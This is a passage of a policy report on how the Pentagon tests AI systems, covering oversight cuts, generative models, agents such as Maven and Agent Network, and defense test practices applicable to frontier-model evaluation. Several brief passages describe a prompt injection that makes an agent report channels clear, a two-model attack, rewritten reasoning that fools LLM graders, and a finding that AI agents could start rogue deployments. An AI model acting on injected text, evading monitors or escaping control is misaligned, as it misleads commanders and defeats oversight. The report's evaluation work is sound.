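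The result changes if crews would recognize a poor classifier after one month and return to the old method. With immediate fielding, they would then find about 206 mines, and any test longer than about 11 days would do harm. But crews rarely notice missed mines, so they could use a poor classifier for years. The case for skipping a test is therefore much stronger for Kessel Run's scheduling tools than for target recognition. The Navy could also avoid most of the harm from waiting by letting crews use the classifier alongside the old method during the test.

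### The case for an honest broker

Kendall told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress sees the test office as "an honest broker" because its reports offer an alternative to what the services say about their own programs. LaPlante also praised the office's candor and said that people need an independent view and a shared understanding of the facts. Zacharias summed up the appeal of a weak test office as "No testers, no failures," and suspected that the cuts were driven by the wish to field systems such as Golden Dome quickly.

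Zacharias, Kendall and LaPlante never directed the office, but Zacharias worked there and had some reason to defend it. Kendall and LaPlante are more persuasive because they ran purchasing organizations that the office's findings could embarrass.

Their argument also answers part of the complaint about duplication. The test office runs no trials, so cutting its staff removes a second group of experts who check the plan and the analysis, not a repeated flight or voyage. Some of that checking may be unnecessary, but an error such as the poor choice of Knifefish test sites is cheapest to fix before the ships sail.

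However, supporters can overstate what the office can do. The magazine cites the KC-46 tanker's cameras, which needed a substantial redesign, as the kind of problem the office should prevent. But the Air Force developed and bought that tanker while the office had its full staff.

### Which delays come from oversight

GAO's December 2025 review of test policy examined eight programs. Officials in nearly half of them had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, and some programs formed a test team only after finishing it. By then, the contract might not give testers access to the contractor's data and models. Air Force testers said getting access had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said many program managers put off testing while dealing with other problems. These delays begin in the program office, so cutting the test office would not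 shorten them.

Testing also gets blamed for problems it only reveals. GAO called it the "canary in the coal mine" for programs that began with unrealistic plans. When the Pentagon and the Navy commented on a draft in November 2025, they complained that GAO had unfairly cited testing as a cause of delays. GAO clarified that the delays came from several factors, including technical problems that programs discovered late. The Pentagon's complaint is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memo from six months earlier, which stated that the test office's extra functions impeded rapid deployment.

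The Defense Science Board found that a rushed schedule can cause delay. Middle-tier programs with compressed timelines took large risks in testing, then lost time when problems appeared during integration. Recent hypersonic missile programs skipped many tests of individual parts and went straight to full-scale tests of complete weapons, and most of those tests failed. The equivalent for a learned component would be taking an untested classifier to sea and discovering on the first day that it cannot read the new sonar's files.

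Some delays come from the way testers work. The board criticized running contractor, developmental and operational tests one after another when a single event could serve all three. Testers at the Air Force Test Center historically held back their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers had to wait to start repairs. Sharing results daily would solve that without weakening the testers' independence. CNAS's 2025 proposal to adapt test safety rules to uncrewed aircraft would also remove a restriction that exists mainly to protect crews.

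Test ranges are another bottleneck. The board counted about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction projects at test facilities. At the recent rate of about $100 million a year, clearing that backlog would take 65 years. A smaller test office would not shorten a program's wait for a range.

Fewer reviews could shorten the time programs spend waiting for the test office to approve their plans. But fewer reviewers may not mean fewer reviews, and a program that stays on the oversight list could wait longer for an overworked action officer. Evidence from GAO and the board shows that several large delays have other causes, but it can't show that oversight delays are small, because neither set out to measure these waits program by program.

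GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to involve testers earlier, test in repeated cycles and collect users' opinions throughout. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 as open. The department expected to finish some of the policy changes by the end of that year and others as late as January 2028.

### The office for responsible AI

The Pentagon also has a central office within CDAO to promote safe and trustworthy AI, but it is not a substitute for an independent tester. The office had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The military services and agencies do most of the detailed work, but a staff of three could still offer very little help with each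 system.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings. The council has resumed meeting but still had no charter when GAO reported. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

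Even with a full staff, the office would have mixed incentives. CDAO officials told GAO that the office's task is to speed up the adoption of AI, both by building trust through rigorous testing and by reducing policy barriers. Good tests can speed adoption, since troops are more likely to use a system that they have reason to trust. But when a test shows that a system is not ready, the office has a reason to interpret the results favorably. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which includes a power to waive test requirements, adds to that pressure.

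The parent organization, CDAO, has also lost standing. In August 2025 it moved down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. It had already abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. An earlier GAO recommendation that the department fully define and identify its AI workforce remains open. Until the department does so, nobody can say with confidence how many of its people can test a model.

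### The missing annual reports

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protest by Warren and Norcross that followed. In mid-August, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the files were still online for anyone who knew the addresses and published its own archive. The page for the current oversight list now requires a government access card.

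The Pentagon called the removal of the links "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture." Security is a legitimate concern, because a list of a weapon's faults helps an enemy. But the office had already prepared these versions for the public, and foreign governments have had years to copy them, so removing the links mainly inconveniences reporters, researchers and congressional staff.

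If the director's annual report is classified or otherwise restricted, the law requires that Congress receive an unrestricted version at the same time. POGO argues that the removal appears to violate a separate statute, which requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Future reports matter more than the old ones. If they reach only Congress, program offices will still face questions from committees, but outside engineers will no longer be able to spot a flawed test.

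### Which functions need independence

Developers can safely do a job themselves if a later test would expose poor work. A job needs independence if the developer could gain from an error that nobody else would catch. For a learned component, a reasonable division would be:

| Function | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Cleaning training data, finding bugs, repeating routine tests after each change | Developer |
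| Building a simulation | Developer, with an independent check against real trials |
| Running trials | Developer or tester, if the tester gets all the raw data |
| Choosing and withholding the final test data and sites | Independent tester |
| Fixing the measures, thresholds and exclusion rules before the trial | Independent tester, after hearing from developers and users |
| Analyzing the results and writing the evaluation | Independent tester |
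| Deciding whether to field the system | A commander or acquisition official |

The official who decides on fielding should be separate from the tester because the decision depends on more than the test. For example, a commander may reasonably accept a classifier with 75% recall if the alternative is a diver searching with a flashlight. The tester's job is to make sure the commander knows the classifier's recall.

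Independent testers can sit with developers and test software as it changes, as they do at Kessel Run. A separate boss, a separate budget and the right to report a bad result protect their independence. AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators on somewhat similar terms. Testers who work beside a team every day may come to want its product to succeed, so a different group should run the final test on withheld data.

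Most of this work can stay with the service test agencies. The Pentagon test office is most useful where a service is likely to favor its own system, or where several services depend on the same one. With about 45 civilian posts, the office cannot examine every AI program closely. It should give priority to systems whose errors could kill people without anyone noticing the cause. A mine classifier should rank near the top, even if it is cheap. A program's cost is a poor guide to the harm a small piece of software can do, although it has traditionally been a main reason for central oversight.

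## Generative models and AI agents in the Pentagon

Testers can score a mine classifier on the single task it performs, but the general-purpose models that the Pentagon now buys from AI companies have no fixed task. A *generative model* produces text, code or images in response to a request, and staff can request almost anything. An *AI agent* is a generative model connected to software that lets it plan several steps, use tools such as databases and keep notes, all with little supervision.

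These models reach far more people than a classifier does. CDAO offers frontier models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to all department personnel on a platform called GenAI.mil. An earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, gained 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 before it closed to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so it gives testers no AI-specific procedures for these tools.

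### Testing a purchased general-purpose model

Suppose a mine-warfare staff uses a purchased language model to turn survey reports into a daily briefing on which channels are safe. A logistics officer uses the same model to schedule divers, and an analyst asks it about a foreign mine. No single score covers all three uses. Testers have to choose a sample of tasks, knowing that users will soon find new ones.

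Grading is harder too. Two good briefings might not share a sentence, so testers can't compare an answer with a stored label. They can write criteria instead, such as "names every channel with an uninspected contact," and have experts apply them.

The vendor keeps the training data private, and it may include much of the public internet, so testers need questions that nobody has published. The vendor also decides when to replace the model or adjust the hidden instructions and filters around it, and it may do so without changing the product's name. Test results from March might therefore not apply to the version in use in June.

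Testing is still feasible. Suppose testers choose 40 common tasks and grade 59 answers on each, which is enough to show 95% reliability if none fails. Grading all 2,360 answers would take about 393 hours of expert time at 10 minutes each. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testing all 32 models in a year would take about 12,600 hours, the work of seven people. Agreeing on the 40 tasks and on what counts as a failure would be harder.

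The choice of tasks matters because reliability varies so much between them. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those rates describe older models, but such a wide range is a good reason to distrust any single score.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins." He directed CDAO to arrange a schedule with vendors that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion." Read strictly, the order requires only the ability to deploy within 30 days and doesn't force CDAO to deploy a model that has failed a test, but an official who takes 60 days to test a model will have missed a target.

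Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with security approvals and contracting. The under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

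The board's power to waive requirements is broader than it may seem. Software on the Software Acquisition Pathway is not automatically subject to the law on testing major programs, so the test requirements for most purchased models come largely from the department's own instructions and manuals, which the board can waive. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

Some waivers will be sensible, because a rule written for software that stays the same for years can delay a chatbot without making it safer. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the 30-day target but still call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue.

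The measures of success are a bigger worry. Hegseth told CDAO to track deployment speed, the length of update cycles, usage and "mission impact," and to base future funding mainly on usage and impact. The strategy also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity," which are aimed at ideological tuning, but it does not require error rates on military tasks. A briefing tool that 5,000 officers open every morning would score well on usage even if it left out one uninspected contact in ten. Hegseth accepted this kind of risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

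### Who does the testing under NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Two of its four pillars are adoption, which requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay," and assurance, which requires them to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." This standard is hard to meet when nobody has written down a model's intended operating conditions.

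The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers because a vendor could no longer replace a tested model unannounced. But the memorandum doesn't define "materially," so a vendor might consider a new content filter too minor to report even if it changes many answers.

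The memorandum and the department's other rules divide the work among several bodies:

| Task | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Writing standard test methods | The Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Setting the deployment schedule and the measures of success | CDAO |
| Waiving test requirements | The Barrier Removal Board |
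| Checking performance before deployment | The organization that deploys the software, under the September 2026 instruction |
| Running an operational test | A service's operational test agency, if the acquisition route requires one |

Among the groups that would test a particular model, only the operational test agency is separate from the people who want to use it. The standard methods were due at the White House within 120 days, by October 3. Officials will publish them only "where appropriate," so the methods could be in use without outsiders knowing what they are.

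The memorandum gives named officials the job of writing test methods and a joint assurance strategy, and the 30-day target for deploying new models comes from the January strategy. The memorandum's text therefore doesn't support Kane and Chaudhry's argument that it named no office responsible for assurance and mandated deployment within a month. A narrower version of their criticism is correct, because the memorandum makes nobody responsible for deciding whether a particular model is good enough, and its planned AI test range depends on money that Congress has yet to provide.

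DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA has also taken a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing companies' models. If the agency shares results from that program, military testers could get a head start on the 30 days.

### Published evaluations

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima within CDAO to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit, released in December 2024, that turns an earlier policy memo into specific assessments and tools for leaders of generative AI projects. Project leaders who use it may well find problems, but the toolkit contains no evidence about any particular model. Hegseth has since told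 CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the January strategy, so some of the toolkit's advice may change.

The clearest published results come from *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a system fail. In spring 2024, CDAO ran an exercise that paid participants for the problems they found. For a second exercise, announced in January 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 clinicians and health analysts to test three language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

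Clinicians are the right people to spot a dangerous summary, and 800 findings give developers plenty to fix. But calculating an error rate also requires the number of questions asked. If 200 participants asked 40 questions each, 800 faulty answers would be an error rate of 10%, compared with 1% if they asked 400 each. This kind of exercise shows what can go wrong, but a hospital would need a random sample of ordinary notes to measure how often it does.

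The Marine Corps' *NAVMC 5239.1* requires recurring tests of generative AI in a controlled environment because the same request can produce different outputs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges CDAO to replace vendor-led and ad hoc evaluation with its own tests and to keep running them after purchase.

### Maven and Agent Network

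The most consequential known use of a language model is in Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September.

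All these figures measure activity. To judge the model, an outsider would need to know how many of its proposed targets were wrong, how many of those the reviewers caught, and how well the same staff would have done without it. Maven also combines image classifiers, databases and human analysts, so even a good overall result would not show how much the language model contributed. The inspectors general's evaluation of Maven is classified, and tests of Claude's role may be too. In March the deputy defense secretary directed leaders to turn Maven into a regular acquisition program by the end of the fiscal year, which should give testers stronger grounds for testing it.

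Agent Network, which the department launched on June 25, goes further. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds," according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. CDAO leads the project with three regional commands, and Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply technology. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and it promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight." The announcement contains no test results, as is normal for a launch, and names no outside tester. The promise would be more credible with one, because CDAO both leads the project and sets the measures of its success.

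Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate all seven of his priority projects, including this one, within six months. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline. Other offices have started building agents. A defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026).

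### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The most detailed public study of how to test such systems is *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026). They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as metrics, protocols and required procedures. For each practice, they identified the underlying assumptions about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen people from operational testing, acquisition, frontier AI evaluation and military AI policy.

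They arrived at eight assumptions in four clusters:

| Cluster | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behavior into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | The set can grow after the test |
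| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| | Evidence holds until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes its behavior under the same version number |
| | The objective is fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text that no specification covers |
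| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | It works quickly, changes in use and hands tasks to other agents |

Sorting behavior into classes fails because similar-looking actions can have very different consequences. In one of the study's examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might sample only the harmless one.

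An agent that chooses its own sources can pick up instructions along with information. If it retrieves a document containing the sentence "report all channels clear," it may treat the sentence as a command. Checking the document's format would not catch this.

Repeated trials of an AI agent are hard to interpret because each trial is a whole chain of steps, called a *trajectory*. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error only about 67% of the time. But errors usually aren't independent. A wrong first search can spoil everything after it, or the agent may notice the mistake and recover, so testers have to run the whole task many times.

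When an AI agent changes its priorities, the resulting plan may not show whether the agent was responding to new intelligence or had misread the commander's intent.

In the best experimental result they cite, attackers got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using both together. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a military planning system, but it shows that testing models separately for safety can miss a danger that arises when they are combined.

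According to Richard and colleagues, the damage is to the *assurance case*, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claim might be that an agent's briefings include every uninspected contact, and the evidence might be 59 flawless briefings in a test. The argument connecting them is that the agent will behave in the fleet as it did in the test. If it has since accumulated six weeks of notes and gained two new databases, the test results are still accurate but support the claim much less.

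This reasoning is persuasive, but the researchers ran no experiments. They inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods. The documents they used were all public, so classified programs or unwritten practice in software factories may already deal with some of the problems. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Program offices can also restore several of the assumptions by design, for example by erasing an agent's memory each night or freezing its list of tools. These limits would make the agent less useful. How much less is unknown, but a program could find out by running both versions.

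### A shared picture of the sea

In one of the study's five scenarios, the assumptions fail together. An agent maintains a single picture of all the ships and submarines around a naval task group. It draws on radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports, decides which source to query next, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the radar loses a contact. The agent infers that the contact was the fishing boat seen earlier and stores "fishing boat, heading north." The officer who takes over at 4 a.m. sees this entry, which isn't marked as a guess. Because the picture has no apparent gap there, the agent doesn't send an aircraft to look, which could have revealed the mistake.

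Testers would have trouble finding the fault. If they compare clear weather with fog, the agent may rely on radar in one and underwater sensors in the other, so a drop in accuracy could come from the fog or from the agent's choice of sources. A short test would also miss most of the errors, because they build up over time. If each four-hour watch turns 2% of the correct entries into wrong guesses and nobody fixes them, a four-hour trial would show an error rate of 2%, but about 11% of the original entries would be wrong after a full day of six watches. The software's version number would not change, so the usual rules would not require a retest.

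The remedies are fairly practical. The agent could label every entry as an observation or an inference and record its source. Testers could run trials that last as long as a real deployment. They could also use an approach the study describes, which is to keep a copy of the system exactly as it was when tested, feed the same sample of live data to the copy and the deployed system, and look for differences. If the ship's agent reports 14 fishing boats and the copy reports 11, someone should investigate. The error may be in the copy, which lacks the context that the ship's agent has legitimately gathered.

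### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims such as "this agent is reliable in command and control." They propose ten narrower claims and look for methods that could support each one. The most useful are these:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent is trusted for one role in stated conditions, for example drafting search plans in a named harbor. Makers of self-driving cars already define such limits by road type, speed and weather. An enemy who changes the conditions on purpose makes military limits harder to state.
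- **Correct trajectories.** Testers can recognize an unsafe path even when the final answer looks fine. An agent might declare a channel clear, correctly, without having opened the survey.
- **Rules enforced in operation.** Separate software checks important actions before they take effect. It could refuse to mark a channel clear while any contact lacks a diver's report, much as the X-62A's software enforced an altitude floor. It couldn't enforce "do not mislead the commander."
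- **Known variation.** Testers run the same task repeatedly from the same starting state and measure how much the results differ, so that operators can later tell a real change from ordinary noise.

Reading thousands of trajectories by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly use another language model to grade them. In one experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's recorded reasoning without changing its actions and raised these graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore want automated graders validated before anyone relies on them, and consider them better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

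Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Even good methods would leave some questions that can be answered only by using the agent. The researchers would give each remaining uncertainty an owner and an expiry date, so officials would have to keep renewing the decision to field an agent. They also point to US medical device rules, which let a maker get advance approval for a limited range of changes. A Pentagon version could let a vendor's small update go live within 30 days but send a new model back for testing.

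### Learning from deployment

Supporters of rapid deployment argue that no laboratory can reproduce the questions that 100,000 users ask during a war, the condition of their data or the enemy's behavior. Hegseth's strategy relies on "continuous field experimentation," in which operators get a tool, report problems within days and receive a fix before the enemy can adapt. Supporters expect human review of the output to keep errors from reaching the battlefield. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technologists working beside Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. This is probably a better way to build a cargo tool than spending a year writing specifications, because a planner quickly finds out if the pallets don't fit.

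The argument depends on reviewers noticing errors, and the human-factors research that Richard and colleagues review gives reasons to doubt that they will. More automation tends to improve routine performance and lower workload, but operators become less aware of the situation and recover more slowly when the automation fails. As a system becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it. Explanations help in some tasks, but in others they make people trust a wrong answer more. Much of this research concerns vehicles, ships and other automated machinery, so it can't show how large the effect is among Maven's users. Kane and Chaudhry suspect that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will make the problem worse. They also warn of the opposite error, in which troops stop using a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

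In studies of remote supervision, the time available to intervene is among the strongest predictors of how well a person takes over. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With ten reviewers working around the clock, each target would get one person's attention for about 14 minutes, and with two reviewers, for less than three. The number of people who reviewed each target in Epic Fury would therefore be one of the most informative figures the Pentagon could release.

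Over-reliance also makes the evidence from deployment less reliable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of these errors at first, but only 5 a few months later, when they have come to trust the agent. Recorded corrections fall by three quarters, so the agent appears much better, although it still makes 50 errors a month.

Testers can detect this by planting errors in an exercise, as the Navy does with dummy mines. If they insert 100 wrong recommendations and the reviewers catch 10, the reviewers are finding about a tenth of the errors. The 5 corrections in the monthly records then suggest about 50 real errors. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers are no more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night shift. A second analyst could check the estimate by reviewing a random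 sample of approved recommendations without seeing the agent's answers. A program that did both would get the evidence its supporters promise from deployment, and it could start with the first hundred users without waiting to reach a hundred thousand.

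## What can be carried over to the evaluation of frontier models

Companies that build frontier models, and the outside groups that check them, could borrow the planted-error exercise almost unchanged. Seven other defense practices are worth considering, and some already have a civilian counterpart. The reasoning for most of them is stronger than the evidence, because defense programs rarely publish enough to compare programs that used a practice with those that didn't.

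### Withheld test data

Developers run many evaluations of frontier models themselves, often on public questions that may have ended up in the training data. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program avoids this by testing models on hidden data. According to NIST (2026), an organization submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST then publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

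NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests. In each, the model receives images and text and answers in text:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

When the program launched in July, it had results from only one example model, an open-source model from fall 2025. So it had not yet shown what can be learned from hidden data about a leading commercial model.

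The defense rules would add to NIST's road map a set of unfamiliar examples, scored separately, and a plan for how the test set will grow. NIST already intends to make the tasks harder as models improve. The road map sets no limit on how often a developer may submit, so repeated submissions could still make the hidden data less useful as a test.

The main burden is collecting and labeling data that nobody has published. NIST has a sensible way to share this work. A hospital that contributes 3,000 labeled scans would learn how well leading models read them, without building its own test system. NIST also promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not secret.

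The statistical case for keeping test data hidden is very strong, but hidden data guards only against memorization and tuning to the test. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on the tested tasks to carry over to new data and tasks.

### Typical users in a stated setting

Many frontier evaluations measure the model alone. When those tests become too easy, companies may rely on the opinions of their own staff instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes such a case in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate its entry-level researchers' jobs. It based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

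Those 16 people knew the work well, but a survey of any size measures only opinion, and 16 is a small sample. Even if all of them had agreed, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view (at 95% confidence).

An operational tester would instead have the model do the work. For example, Anthropic could choose 40 tasks that would each take a new researcher a week, give them to both researchers and the model, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who did which. The researchers would need 40 person-weeks, which is feasible for a large company, though the company might release a new model before the grading was finished. The testers should also include people from outside the company, because Anthropic's staff are probably better than most at getting good work out of Claude, much as a contractor's engineers can work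 around a weapon's weak spots.

The support for field trials in the defense record comes mainly from examples of faults they exposed, such as the sensor that lost data during the Cyber Yankee exercise. These examples are good evidence that field trials find problems, but they don't show how often the trials change decisions about whether to release a system.

### Results by condition

NIST plans to score each of its first three tests with a single measure. For public safety images it will use a *detection cost function*, which usually weights each kind of error by how harmful it is and how often it can occur:

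cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of emergencies) + (cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate × share of other images)

Suppose 1% of the images show an emergency and a miss is weighted 10 times as heavily as a false alarm. A model that misses 10% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images has an average weighted error of 0.0595. A model that misses 30% and raises false alarms on 3% has almost the same error, 0.0597. A fire department choosing between them would want to know each model's miss and false alarm rates, and whether the misses were mostly at night.

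Outside evaluators sometimes publish this kind of detail. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, but other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. A reader who saw only "twice as fast" would be far too confident in the figure.

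Breaking down results by condition requires more trials, as it did for the mine classifier. Grading 59 answers in each of 20 conditions, at 10 minutes per answer, would take nearly 200 hours of expert time. The case for this practice depends least on evidence from experience, because an average can hide a failure in any field.

### Test depth set by risk

Frontier developers usually base their scrutiny of a model on what it can do. They define capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets more tests or stronger safeguards. Defense testers also consider the mission, so the same language model would need many more trials for summarizing a patient's drug allergies than for summarizing a meeting.

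A developer cannot assess every use its customers will invent, so this work would fall mostly to the hospital or agency that deploys the model. Writing the assessment takes little effort, but it may be hard to find someone there who can run the resulting tests.

There is little evidence that matching the depth of testing to risk works well, and people in a hurry can rate their own project as low-risk. Even careful people disagree about which category applies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who is not working to the project's deadline should therefore assign the risk category.

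### Public reporting of a test's limits

METR opens its reports with a statement of what the company made it remove. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

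beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) similarly states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. The text is a repost of the opening of METR's August report on an incident at OpenAI, for which three investigators spent six days on the company's premises.

The Pentagon test office judges whether each test was adequate separately from whether the system did well. Evaluators of frontier models could do the same by adding a paragraph to their reports, stating for example that testing was "adequate for English, inadequate for other languages." The main drawback is embarrassment, though the paragraph could also show an attacker where the tests are weak.

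*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers lose without such candor. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI sped up its researchers' work less than twofold. Its private report gave a central estimate just below twofold and said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the uncertainty, and outsiders learned of the difference because METR had access to the private version.

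The US government has been less open about its own tests of frontier models. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The deputy director of the National Security Agency did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta. The administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents it had sued for, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some of this secrecy may protect test questions, but a hospital that hears a model has been through the government's tests cannot find out what they measured.

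### Triggers for retesting

Outside assessments of frontier developers have tended to be scheduled by date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The report found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments," meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not make them very hard to stop. METR expected that to change substantially within months, so the finding could be out of date well before the next assessment.

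The delay can be long even for a single company. METR took about 16 weeks, until November 5, to publish its view that Anthropic's July 15 models might have crossed the early warning threshold.

A defense-style plan would list in advance the changes that require new tests, such as a new model, a new tool, longer memory or a different safety filter. Developers could run a fixed set of automated tests after every change at little cost, and reserve expert assessments for changes that moved the scores or brought a model close to a threshold. Richard and colleagues borrow a related idea, that evidence expires, from fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. Those fields have long used it, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown which triggers for retesting would catch dangerous changes in a frontier model.

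### A report the developer cannot block

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk teams have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to a Ukrainian article on the announcement (Syzov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

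The access OpenAI gave in August was narrower. Its three visitors, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, came to investigate a single incident, according to the text beSpacific reposted. They published their own report, but OpenAI could redact information from it.

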